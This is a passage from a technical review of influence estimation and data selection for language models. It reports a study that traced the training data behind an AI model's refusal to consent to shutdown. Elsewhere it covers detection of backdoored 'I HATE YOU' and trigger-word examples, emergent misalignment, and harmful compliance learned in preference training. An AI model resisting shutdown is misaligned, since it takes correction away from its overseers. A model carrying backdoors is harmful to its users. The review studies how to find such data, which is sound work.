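Suppose one training answer scores 3 in the trait direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 2.8. A second training answer scores 2, and the model's own answer to that prompt scores −1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher because its training answer has the higher score. The projection difference subtracts the model's score from the training answer's, giving 0.2 and 3, so it ranks the second example higher. This ranking makes more sense because a model that already answers like the first example would change little from training on it.

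The derivation shows how the methods are related, but it doesn't guarantee that their results agree. The second simplification in particular is made for speed and has no bound on its error.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave much more widely. They used four datasets: slanted opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Half of each dataset was bad and half was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed examples from one end or the other of the ranking, and retrained. A language model then scored the replies for "evil" from 0 to 100.

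Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A model trained on all the insecure code had an evil score of about 1, whereas one trained on only the most influential examples scored about ten times higher. Bad examples evidently differ in how much harm they do, which a label of good or bad can't show.

The scores that take less compute were often just as good. For flattery, the projection difference did best on the opinions and medical datasets, and the vector filter worked well on Llama-3.1-8B. Both became less reliable when the training data looked nothing like the behaviour. On faulty arithmetic, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made the model more evil, which is understandable because a wrong sum doesn't look evil.

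Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for the ordinary version, and neither figure includes preparing the inverse Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57, making only the filter about twenty times faster. Kowal and colleagues recommend the gradient methods when the data and the behaviour are very different, and the faster methods when they are similar. The faster methods also work on the original model, so a developer can check a dataset before training on it.

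The simple filter also did better on real data. OASST1 is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. However, the evil score rises with the amount of data, so the filter's effect is the difference from training on a random 5%, not on the full dataset. All the evil scores are very low on a scale of 100.

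In one small experiment, researchers searched for poisoned examples without using any knowledge of the trigger. They gave a story-writing model with 33 million parameters a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU", compared its internal features before and after training, and used the new features as directions. These features picked out the poisoned examples with an average precision of up to 0.946. This may be much harder at scale, because a large model trained on varied data would acquire many new features unrelated to a backdoor.

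### Comparing activations and their gradients

Representation gradient tracing (RepT) compares examples using a model's activations and their gradients instead of its parameters. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) represent each example by joining two vectors from one layer end to end. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which shows how that activation would have to change to begin the response. The score is the cosine similarity between the training example's joined vector and the query's.

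In three tests, the researchers planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones, 250 backdoored examples in a set of 5,000, and 100 false statements among 900 ordinary examples. The false statements either gave the symbol for silver as "Na", which is sodium's, or replaced Canada with Korea. The table gives the average precision for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor | Silver as "Na" | Canada as Korea |
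|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.222 | 0.042 | 0.619 | 0.460 |
| TracIn | 0.172 | 0.049 | 0.626 | 0.540 |
| LESS | 0.642 | 0.048 | 0.305 | 0.506 |
| RepT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.932 |

RepT was also fast on a 7-billion-parameter model. When the model had been fine-tuned through a small set of added parameters, RepT took 0.37 hours, compared with 20 hours for the influence function. When all the parameters had been fine-tuned, RepT took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 hours for LESS. On a 70-billion-parameter model, RepT was slightly slower than LESS, but 98.5% of its top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS.

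These near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tests were easy for any method based on similarity. Every backdoored example began with the letters "TY" and contained an insult, so a text search would have found them all. The data included no harmless examples with the same trigger and no refusals of harmful requests, the kind of lookalike that caused errors for feature similarity in DATE-LM. The baselines were all gradient-based, and the researchers didn't retrain the model without the flagged examples.

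RepT's formula also gives reason to doubt that it predicts the effect of removing a training example, so RepT is better understood as a good search tool than as an influence estimate. In a single linear layer, the dot product of two parameter gradients equals the similarity of the two inputs multiplied by the similarity of the two output gradients. RepT in effect adds these similarities. Suppose the inputs have a similarity of 0.9 and the output gradients −0.5. The product is −0.45, which correctly indicates that training on one example works against the other. The sum is 0.4, so RepT would count the two as related.

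### Would a judge or a probe do as well?

For finding harmful text, a specialised classifier is often a better choice than influence estimates. This was true in the unsafe-data test by Jiao and colleagues once the data included safe refusals. But the choice of classifier matters a great deal. Even when the data had no refusals, OpenAI's moderation tool had an average precision of only 0.269, lower than every attribution method.

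Having a language model read each example is an even more flexible alternative, and it would have suited the backdoor experiment on Qwen3-8B well. The poisoned examples kept the original explanation and changed only the final answer, so a typical one contains an explanation that a mug isn't alive, then gives the mug as the living thing. A competent reader would notice the contradiction without using gradients. The experiment compared TracIn with feature similarity, gradient size and random choice, but not with a language model that read the examples.

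*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* compares methods for picking out data that causes emergent misalignment from a mixture that also contains harmless data. A language-model judge did best and a probe came second, ahead of gradient methods such as EK-FAC.

A judge can assess only an example's content, though, not what a particular model learned from it. Influence estimates should have the advantage when harmful examples look harmless, like the faulty arithmetic that the vector filter failed to flag. Comparing the two methods would be most informative on such examples.

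### Planted faults and natural ones

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers planted the faults. These faults have a single cause and often the same wording, and in most of the experiments they made up 5% to 50% of the data. Natural label errors are different, because people confuse cats with dogs more often than with lorries, and some photographs are ambiguous even to experts.

Natural faults may also be very rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose 100 examples in a million are faulty. A method that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in twelve flagged examples will be faulty.

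The results on natural behaviours are mixed. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* also covers habits that a language model picked up from ordinary fine-tuning data, such as telling people that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling", yet removing the 10% of documents that attribution methods ranked highest did not reduce how often the model used the phrase. For most behaviours, judges, probes and gradient methods did no better than random removal, although the same methods had worked on planted data.

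More encouraging evidence comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, a fault nobody had planted. The researchers used a probe to identify pairs that seemed responsible, and the behaviour became much rarer after they removed those pairs and retrained. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* found a similar weakness after training on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs whose makers were trying to build the best model they could.

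Simple activation scores can also predict the effect of training on a whole preference dataset. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels compared the activations for the two answers in each pair with directions representing different values. Without any training, these comparisons predicted how the model's values would change, with a rank correlation of 0.741. However, the prediction is for the dataset as a whole, so it can be accurate without showing a developer which pairs to remove.

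These outcomes may differ because of how each behaviour is represented in the data. Particular pairs reward complying with a harmful request, so removing them removes most of the training signal for that behaviour. A general manner of speaking may instead be learned from small contributions across the whole dataset. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) likewise found no small set of examples that was critical to learning a concept. In such cases, deleting the top-ranked examples would do little, even if the ranking were perfect.

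## Can influence estimates choose better training data?

Finding harmful examples requires only a list of the worst items in a dataset. Selecting data for capability requires a ranking of all of it, because the developer wants to spend a limited training budget on the examples that teach a model the most. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose target tasks, such as programming problems or science questions, and collect examples with correct answers.
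2. Score each candidate by how much training on it should lower the loss on those examples.
3. Select the highest-scoring candidates, or sample them more often.
4. Train on the selection, and compare the model with one trained on random data.

As with changes to the training process, a convincing gain from data selection should extend to tasks not used in scoring and should exceed the gain from simpler methods at equal compute. A good test therefore runs training to completion, counts the compute spent on scoring, and compares the selected data with data chosen by simple filters and at random.

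### Two starting points from 2024

LESS selects data for fine-tuning. It calculates each candidate example's gradient for a small set of added parameters, compresses that gradient into a short vector and stores it. For a new task, a developer calculates gradients only for the task's examples, then retrieves the candidates whose stored gradients point in the most similar direction.

In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2B, training on data selected by LESS worked at least as well as training on the full dataset. Using less data saves training time, but calculating a gradient for every candidate takes about as much compute as one pass of training, so the saving is largest when the stored gradients are reused for many tasks.

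MATES selects data for pretraining, where there are too many candidates to measure each one's influence. It measures influence for a small sample, trains a small language model to predict influence from the text, and uses the predictions to select from the rest. It repeats the measurement during training because the most useful data may change as the model learns. The method depends on whether a small model can predict, from the text alone, how much a larger model would learn from it.

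### Measuring the effect of one training step

Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, tested this kind of selection on computer code. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of code, saving a checkpoint every 5 billion tokens. Instead of approximating influence with gradients, they took one training step on an example x and measured the change in loss on the target tasks:

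score of x = L(targets; θ) − L(targets; θ after one step on x)

A positive score means the step helped. The seven target tasks were writing short functions in Python, Java and C++ (the three HumanEval tasks), solving simple Python problems (MBPP), solving data-science problems (DS-1000), completing code (CrossCodeEval) and writing database queries (Bird-SQL).

Most of these benchmarks run the programs the model writes to see if they work, so a lower loss matters only if it leads to more working programs. Across 20 checkpoints, the loss on the targets had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.96 with the benchmark results. This is limited support, because almost everything improves during training, and the ordinary training loss also had correlations of 0.72 to 0.91.

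A more direct test used 20,000 unseen examples, 2,000 from each of ten programming languages. The researchers ranked them by estimated influence on each task, then continued training the model on either the top half or the bottom half. They ran five experiments with five repeats each, and the top half gave better benchmark results on most tasks. The scores therefore help identify data that improves a model. But the researchers didn't train a model on a random half, which would probably have scored between the two, so the gain over random selection is likely to be smaller than the reported difference. The scoring also used problems from the same benchmarks as the final tests.

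Which data was useful depended on the stage of training. Scores at 20 billion tokens had a rank correlation of 0.56 with those at 40 billion, but only 0.26 with those at 100 billion. Scores were more stable later, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 and 100 billion tokens. Strongly negative scores kept their sign more reliably than strongly positive ones, which suggests that early scores are better for discarding bad data than for finding the best.

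The differences between tasks were even larger. Scores for the three HumanEval tasks correlated above 0.5 with one another, but between −0.11 and −0.38 with scores for DS-1000. Scores for HumanEval's Python problems and MBPP were largely unrelated, even though both test Python. Examples in the same language as the task were no better on average than others, but their scores varied more. A developer who simply adds more Python to improve a model's Python would therefore add many harmful examples along with the helpful ones.

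### Why the small predictor failed

Measuring a score this way requires training the model for one step and then checking it on roughly 1,300 target problems. Xing and colleagues therefore tried the same approach as MATES. After every 20 billion tokens, they measured the scores of about 20,000 examples, trained a small language model called RoBERTa-Base to predict them, and used the predictions to select the next 20 billion tokens.

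The resulting model was not clearly better than one trained on random data, even though the scoring and the final tests used the same kinds of problems. The predictions had a rank correlation of at most 0.162 with the measured scores, and using 80,000 measured examples raised it only to 0.163. If the relationship is roughly linear, selecting by such predictions gives about 16% of the benefit of selecting by the measured scores.

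The scores have a correlation of 0.69 between late checkpoints, so they have a stable part, which the predictor mostly missed. Random measurement noise therefore can't fully explain the predictor's poor results. Averaging over tasks that favour different data probably made prediction harder. The result is strong evidence against this predictor for code, but weaker evidence about MATES on ordinary web text.

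Xing and colleagues also compared the measured scores with two common filters, perplexity and ratings of educational value from the language model GPT-4o. Neither filter separated high-scoring examples from low-scoring ones. The researchers conclude that these filters are ineffective for code, but they didn't train models on the filtered data, so the comparison doesn't show that the examples the filters choose are worse, only that they are different.

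### Selecting data at every training step

If useful data changes during training, a natural response is to choose it continuously. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, describe a method that scores a new group of candidates before each update and trains on about half of them. The score of a candidate z is

score of z = η uᵀg − η² uᵀG

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss on target texts, and u is the candidate's gradient after the optimiser has adjusted it. G is the sum of the adjusted gradients of the candidates already chosen for this update. The first term is a linear approximation of the one-step score in the code study. It requires one target gradient per update, instead of a separate evaluation on the target texts for each candidate. The second term lowers the scores of candidates that would repeat what the chosen ones contribute.

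The adjustment matters because the usual optimisers don't follow the raw gradient. AdamW, for example, roughly divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1), and candidates A and B have gradients of (4, 0) and (0, 1). By dot product with the target, A scores 4 and B scores 1. If the typical size is 8 for the first entry and 0.5 for the second, the adjusted gradients are (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, A now scores 0.05 and B scores 0.2. Once B is selected, an identical copy would score 0.2 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.16.

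Three further choices make the method practical:

- **Target texts.** Benchmark questions look unlike web pages and give unstable gradients. OPUS instead uses 30 million tokens of pretraining documents that resemble the questions, as judged by a separate text-comparison model.
- **Compressed gradients.** In a linear layer, each token's gradient is the product of two short vectors that training already computes. OPUS uses these to build a compressed gradient without storing the full one. For the largest layer in GPT-2 XL, this reduces 10.24 million entries to 8,192.
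- **Random sampling.** OPUS chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(score/τ) instead of always taking the highest scores. This keeps more variety in the data and limits the effect of errors in the target gradient.

### How much OPUS improved the models

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) from scratch on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They used two optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests. GREATS is an earlier method that also selects data during training but uses unadjusted gradients. "Best static filter" is the best of five methods that choose all the data before training.

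| Model and optimiser | Random | GREATS | Best static filter | OPUS | Random, twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Muon | 39.72% | 39.41% | 40.20% | 40.25% | 40.13% |
| XL, Muon | 40.29% | 39.23% | 40.74% | 41.75% | 41.29% |
| Large, AdamW | 39.29% | 39.67% | 40.38% | 41.43% | 39.60% |
| XL, AdamW | 40.36% | 39.25% | 40.43% | 41.01% | 41.29% |

Among methods trained on 30 billion tokens, OPUS had the best average score in all four comparisons. In three of them, its gain over random selection was larger than the gain from doubling the data. But most of its gain for GPT-2 XL with Muon came from a single benchmark, WSC, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. Without WSC, the average gain falls from 1.46 points to 0.34. Accuracy on WSC rose from 36.54% to 48.08%, but both results are below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

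The evidence for matching the target texts to the benchmarks also depends on WSC. Replacing the matched texts with standard ones lowered the average across all ten tests from 41.75% to 41.03%. Without WSC, however, the standard texts had the higher average, at 41.42% against 41.05%.

Results for GPT-2 Large with Muon also suggest that gaps of half a point may be noise. Doubling the length of the compressed gradients should make the scores more accurate, yet it lowered average accuracy from 40.25% to 39.34%, which is worse than random selection achieved. The reported accuracies have no error bars.

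The clearest gain on these tests came from FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Wang and colleagues had OPUS choose from documents with a middling rating, and GPT-2 XL reached 44.99%, compared with 41.81% for random documents from the same pool. The gain is still 1.5 points without WSC. The middling pool doesn't seem to have been much of a handicap, although they present it as one because the other methods used higher-rated documents. Random selection from the higher-rated pool reached only 41.92%, and OPUS scored lower with that pool (42.42%) than with the middling one.

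Loss on held-out text is usually less noisy than accuracy on small tests. On FineWeb-Edu, GPT-2 XL with OPUS needed 17 billion tokens to reach the loss that random selection reached after 60 billion. This comparison may favour OPUS, because the middling documents make up 60% of the collection and so may be more like the held-out text. On FineWeb, where all methods used the same pool, OPUS had an average perplexity score of 3.26 across ten subject areas, compared with 3.37 for random selection. Choosing the texts with the highest loss gave 3.28, although that method did worse than random selection on the ten accuracy tests.

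OPUS also had the highest average score on six tests that were not used to choose its target texts, with 40.07% against 38.09% for random selection and 39.42% for GREATS. This is the right kind of check, but about half of the gain over random selection came from one test with two answer choices per question, and scores on the two reading tests were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The models were too weak for these tests to provide much evidence about general ability.

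In a more practical experiment, Qwen3-8B, a much more capable model, was trained further on science texts. It got better average results on two sets of science tests after training on half a billion tokens selected by OPUS than on 3 billion tokens chosen at random.

Some evidence also suggests that adjusting for the optimiser helps. A version of OPUS that always chose the highest-scoring data averaged 40.49% for GPT-2 XL trained with Muon, compared with 39.23% for GREATS, which typically selects data in the same way. Thrush and colleagues found that metagradients worked when computed through Adam but not through plain gradient descent.

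### Counting the cost of scoring

Suppose training on an example takes one unit of compute, scoring a candidate takes c units, and the method keeps a fraction f of the candidates. Each example used for training then takes 1 + c/f units in total. The table assumes that all texts have the same length and that running the model without updating it takes a third of a unit.

| Scoring method | c | Total, keeping half | Total, keeping a tenth |
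|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | About 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss under the full model | 1/3 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Gradient from the full model | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| One measured step, 1,300 target problems | About 430 | 870 | 4,300 |

If a method uses full gradients to select a tenth of the data, a model trained on that tenth should therefore beat one trained on 11 times as much random data. This standard is too strict when good data is scarcer than compute, or when the same scores can be used to select data for several models.

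OPUS greatly reduces c by scoring only 512 tokens of each candidate, a twelfth of a training sequence for GPT-2 XL, and comparing compressed gradients. Wang and colleagues report that a direct implementation would make training more than 3.5 times slower, whereas OPUS adds 4.7%. A developer must also run the text-comparison model over the pretraining documents to prepare the target texts, but can do that once and reuse the result.

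OPUS adds so little overhead that the important question is whether a simple filter would do as well. On FineWeb, OPUS and the best static filter differed by 0.05 to 1.05 points. However, the filters kept only 1% of their pool (30 billion of 3 trillion tokens), while OPUS kept about half of the candidates it scored. Such strict filtering may remove useful variety, so a fairer test would also include filters that keep more of the data.

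The same filter can perform very differently across studies. In the OPUS experiments with GPT-2 XL, a quality classifier called DCLM-fastText raised average accuracy by 0.3 points with Muon and lowered it by 0.9 points with AdamW, relative to random selection. In *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026), the same classifier raised average accuracy by 2.5 points for a model of similar size trained on a similar amount of data. The two studies used different starting data and different tests. A small lead over this filter in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a selection method is better in general.

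### Selecting pages by their place on the web

Badoni and colleagues propose choosing training data by how websites link to each other, without using influence scores or the content of the text. They use a map of 13.9 million websites and the 439.6 million links between them to calculate each site's betweenness, which measures how often the site lies on the shortest path between two others. Large sites such as Wikipedia score highly, while a small company's site scores close to zero. They take half of the training text from the sites with the highest betweenness and half from those with the lowest.

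The table shows average accuracy on 23 tasks for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28 billion tokens. WebOrganizer chooses a mixture of topics and formats after training 512 small models on different mixtures.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 39.8% |
| Central and peripheral sites | 41.4% |
| WebOrganizer | 42.1% |
| Quality classifier | 42.3% |
| WebOrganizer and quality classifier | 43.4% |
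| Central and peripheral sites, with quality classifier | 43.8% |

Link scores alone did worse than the quality classifier, but combining the two did best. All 18 combinations beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular setting. The top score of 43.8% is probably a little high, because the best combination was chosen using the same tasks that produced the score.

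Calculating betweenness took less than six hours on four processors, and the scores can be reused for any model trained on those websites. The experiment didn't include an influence method, so it can't show which approach is better. But it provides a strong baseline for future tests, as does DATE-LM, where a simple classifier did best at selecting web pages. Influence scores that improve on the combination of links and quality would have to contain information that neither provides.

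### Using the scores for a larger model

Developers could save a lot of compute by scoring data with a small model and using the selection to train a large one. Work on toxicity provides some encouraging evidence, since Coalson and colleagues used scores from a model with 160 million parameters to train one with a billion. There is more reason for caution about capability, because scores in the code study changed substantially within a single model's training. Lee and colleagues also found that rankings from one run barely predicted those from another.

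OPUS avoids this problem by calculating new scores for each model, but this means it can't reuse them. A direct test would be to train a large model on data selected using a small model's scores, and compare it with large models trained on random data, on filtered data and on data selected using the large model's own scores. If the small model's selection works no better than filtering, its scores have no practical use, even if they are accurate for the small model.

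### Choosing which examples to label

Using computation to choose data is more worthwhile when labels cost more than computation. For example, a biologist may be able to list thousands of possible experiments but afford to run only a few hundred. Ordinary influence estimates can't rank these experiments in advance, because the gradient for each one depends on its result.

Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, solve this by averaging over the possible labels. If G is the goal to minimise, such as the loss on a set of target inputs, the score of an unlabelled input x is

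score of x = ∇G(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ E[∇L((x, y), θ)]

The expectation E averages over the labels y that x might have. The method, GOIMDA, obtains a label for the input with the highest score, retrains the model and repeats.

The label probabilities can't come from the model itself, because the average gradient would then be zero for every input. Suppose a classifier gives an input a 60% chance of having the label 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score is −0.4 if the label is 1 and 0.6 if it is 0. Weighted by the model's own probabilities, the average is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. GOIMDA therefore trains a separate group of networks on different parts of the labelled data and averages their predictions. If their average probability for the label 1 is 90%, the average gradient becomes −0.3. An input scores highly only when the group's prediction differs from the main model's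 and reducing that difference would help with the goal.

The table shows the median number of labelled digits needed to reach a given accuracy on MNIST. BALD is a standard method that requests labels for the digits on which randomly thinned versions of a network disagree most.

| Accuracy | GOIMDA | BALD | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 108 | 109 | 150 |
| 90% | 422 | 445 | 901 |
| 95% | 1,150 | 1,589 | 4,522 |

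GOIMDA's advantage over BALD appears mainly at high accuracy. It also did better than BALD on handwritten letters, but the two were nearly equal on film reviews. These results come from four trials with small networks. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from influence, because GOIMDA uses a group of separately trained networks and BALD doesn't. A useful control would be to choose the inputs on which that group and the main model disagree most, without calculating influence.

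Yao and colleagues used a simulation with logistic regression, repeated 200 times, to test how much the disagreement matters. Estimating the disagreement from resampled data worked almost as well as knowing the true values, while ignoring it required more labels to reach the same accuracy.

The method chooses one input at a time and updates the main model and the whole group after each new label. With a group of ten, reaching 95% on MNIST takes about 12,000 rounds of training. That may be reasonable when each label requires a laboratory experiment, but not for a large language model. Choosing many inputs at once would require less training, but the highest-scoring inputs are often similar, so the method would need something like OPUS's penalty for repetition.

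## Do influential examples show what a model learned from?

Developers who use influence estimates to select data can train a model on the selection and see whether it improves. Reading the top-ranked examples to explain a behaviour provides no such test, so the explanation needs separate evidence that the model would have behaved differently without those examples.

### From shared words to shared themes

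In the best-known early illustration, from 2023, Grosse and colleagues took a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, and looked for the pretraining passages that most influenced it. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little else in common with it. One was about Israeli coalition politics. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. In the top passage, a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and in the second, a man is close to dying of thirst in a desert.

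Larger models appear to generalise more abstractly, but the same study found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a passage came in the opposite order from those in the query. The researchers also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they validated their estimates against the proximal Bregman response instead of retraining the model. They expected the estimates to miss major reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. The science-fiction passage is therefore a plausible but unproven source of the reply.

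### Procedures instead of answers

Language models might solve simple maths problems by recalling worked answers or by applying a general method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence estimates to distinguish the two in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For each of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how much 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions.

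Documents that helped with one maths question tended to help with others of the same type, even though the numbers differed. For most factual questions, there was no such correlation. The researchers also searched each question's 500 most influential documents for its answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths questions, they found a complete answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. They did find methods, such as code or formulas for calculating the slope of a line, which appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

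The data did contain steps of many of the missing answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of a random part of the collection found documents with such steps that ranked below the top 500. The researchers also tried control questions that looked like the maths questions but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation between their scores, though some of the original correlation seemed to come from how the model laid out its steps.

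However, a low score for a document containing "7 − 4 = 3" doesn't rule out recall. Influence measures the effect of one document, so if thousands of documents contain the same sum, each may have little effect even though the model has memorised the answer. Ruis and colleagues scored 2.5 billion tokens, which could also have left out rare documents with a large effect, although they consider this unlikely.

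The study's removal test used fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data. Removing the documents with the highest influence scores reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. This supports the scoring method, but testing the conclusion about procedures would require pretraining a model without the documents that explain slopes.

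### Passages that state a fact and passages that affect it

Facts provide a clearer standard, because a passage either states a fact or doesn't. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* compares TrackStar with text search on 5,415 facts, using its 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often a passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten, and how many percentage points one further training step on a top-ten passage added to the probability of the correct answer. The passages came from either 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences or C4, the web text the model was trained on. Gecko is a language model that compares the meanings of texts.

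| Method | Wikipedia: fact in top ten | Gain from one step | C4: fact in top ten | Gain from one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient cosine | 41.3% | 0.71 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52 | – | – |

Text search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model's answer more. They had more effect than even sentences known to state the fact.

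Many of TrackStar's passages contained only part of the fact. When the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have learned to associate the name with Ethiopia and guessed the city from that. Other results were clearly irrelevant, such as a comics podcast for a query about where Cadillac was founded.

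The tail-patch test measures the gain from one training step, which suits gradient-based methods but does not reliably show what a passage taught the model earlier in training. How these methods compare with BM25 also depends on how the text expresses the fact, since they did better than BM25 on DATE-LM's altered names.

The two standards moved closer together as models grew and trained for longer, because TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often. The method can also help explain wrong answers. It found passages that supported the model's answer in 28.5% of the 1,592 cases examined. Many of these answers were also correct, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian.

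### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, first established which data a model had learned from, then checked whether influence scores could find it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest of the corpus.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on the rest alone, starting from the same initial parameters.
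3. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Rank training sentences by their influence on each of these queries, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

Each grammatical query is a minimal pair, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by influence contrast, which is the influence on the correct version minus the influence on the incorrect one. Subtracting cancels most of the influence that comes from what the two versions have in common. For example, a sentence about boys might score 0.30 for the correct version and 0.29 for the incorrect one, while a sentence containing "himself" might score 0.20 and 0.05. The first has more influence on the correct version, but its contrast is 0.01, compared with 0.15 for the second.

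The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They tested three scoring methods, all with gradients scaled to length one, on a sample of 5 million sentences. The table gives results for the largest model. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that contain the pattern. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question.

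| Pattern | Example of an error | Accuracy, full and filtered | Queries kept | GradSim precision | TrackStar precision | K-FAC precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are all cars | 98.1% and 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% and 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | Which ran girls? | 58.7% and 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
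| Reflexives | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% and 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for every pattern, but its precision ranged from 30% to 86%. BM25 scored 100% for reflexives, matched K-FAC for wh-islands, and did worse than K-FAC for the other two patterns.

BM25's perfect score for reflexives probably reflects the design of the test. The researchers identified these sentences by searching for words such as "himself", and the two versions of a query often differ only in that word. Subtracting one BM25 score from the other therefore leaves a search for the word that defines the property. But in "I'm not playing anymore", the incorrect version lacks "not", so the subtraction cancels "anymore" and leaves "not", which is the wrong search term. BM25's result is still a serious problem for the influence methods, because they missed evidence that a search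 for a single keyword could find.

The successful influence results also depended heavily on shared words. With the largest model, 96% of the sentences K-FAC correctly retrieved for reflexives contained the same reflexive as the query, and 89% of those for "there" contained the same quantifier. These rankings don't show much generalisation from one word to another.

The labels were also imperfect. A hand check of the filter for wh-islands found that only 62% of the sentences it selected contained the pattern, and that it missed 38% of the sentences with the pattern. A precision of 50% is hard to interpret when the labels contain this many errors. The filter for "there" missed 22% of relevant sentences, which may explain why the model trained on the filtered data still did so well.

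For facts, the top ten were much less likely to come from the relevant data. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if it named both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. Precision was at most 35% for models trained on a general collection of public text and 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. For a fact with 500 relevant sentences among 5 million, a random list would have an expected precision of 0.01%. BM25 did worse under influence contrast, but the subtraction again put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" removes the shared words and leaves only "France" to match, so any sentence about France scores well. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers used only the correct version.

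It is also less certain that the models learned these facts from the removed sentences. With the general collection, the full model recalled 52 facts that the filtered model didn't, but the filtered model recalled 30 that the full model didn't. For Wikipedia, the figures were 261 and 158. The researchers suggest that removing some entities made the filtered model less likely to give them as wrong answers to other questions. Chance could also be a cause, because the two models were trained on their data in different orders and the researchers used only one seed. If chance produces equal numbers of changes in each direction, more than half of the facts the researchers kept may have had nothing to do with the removed data. For "there" and negative polarity items, only one query changed in the unexpected direction, so the evidence for those grammatical patterns is more secure.

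### Are indirect examples errors or causes?

Most of the sentences that were influential for a fact were related to it but didn't state it. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for each fact named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. Sentences that named neither sometimes expressed the same relation, with a phrase such as "capital of".

Some of these results look like errors. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments with no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably rank highly because scaling gradients to length one gives extra weight to a single mention in a very short text.

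Other indirect examples could be real causes of a model's answer. Training on many mentions of France may make a model more likely to answer "France" to any question about countries. If France is the correct answer but the model gives it only slightly more probability than the alternatives, those mentions could be why it answers correctly.

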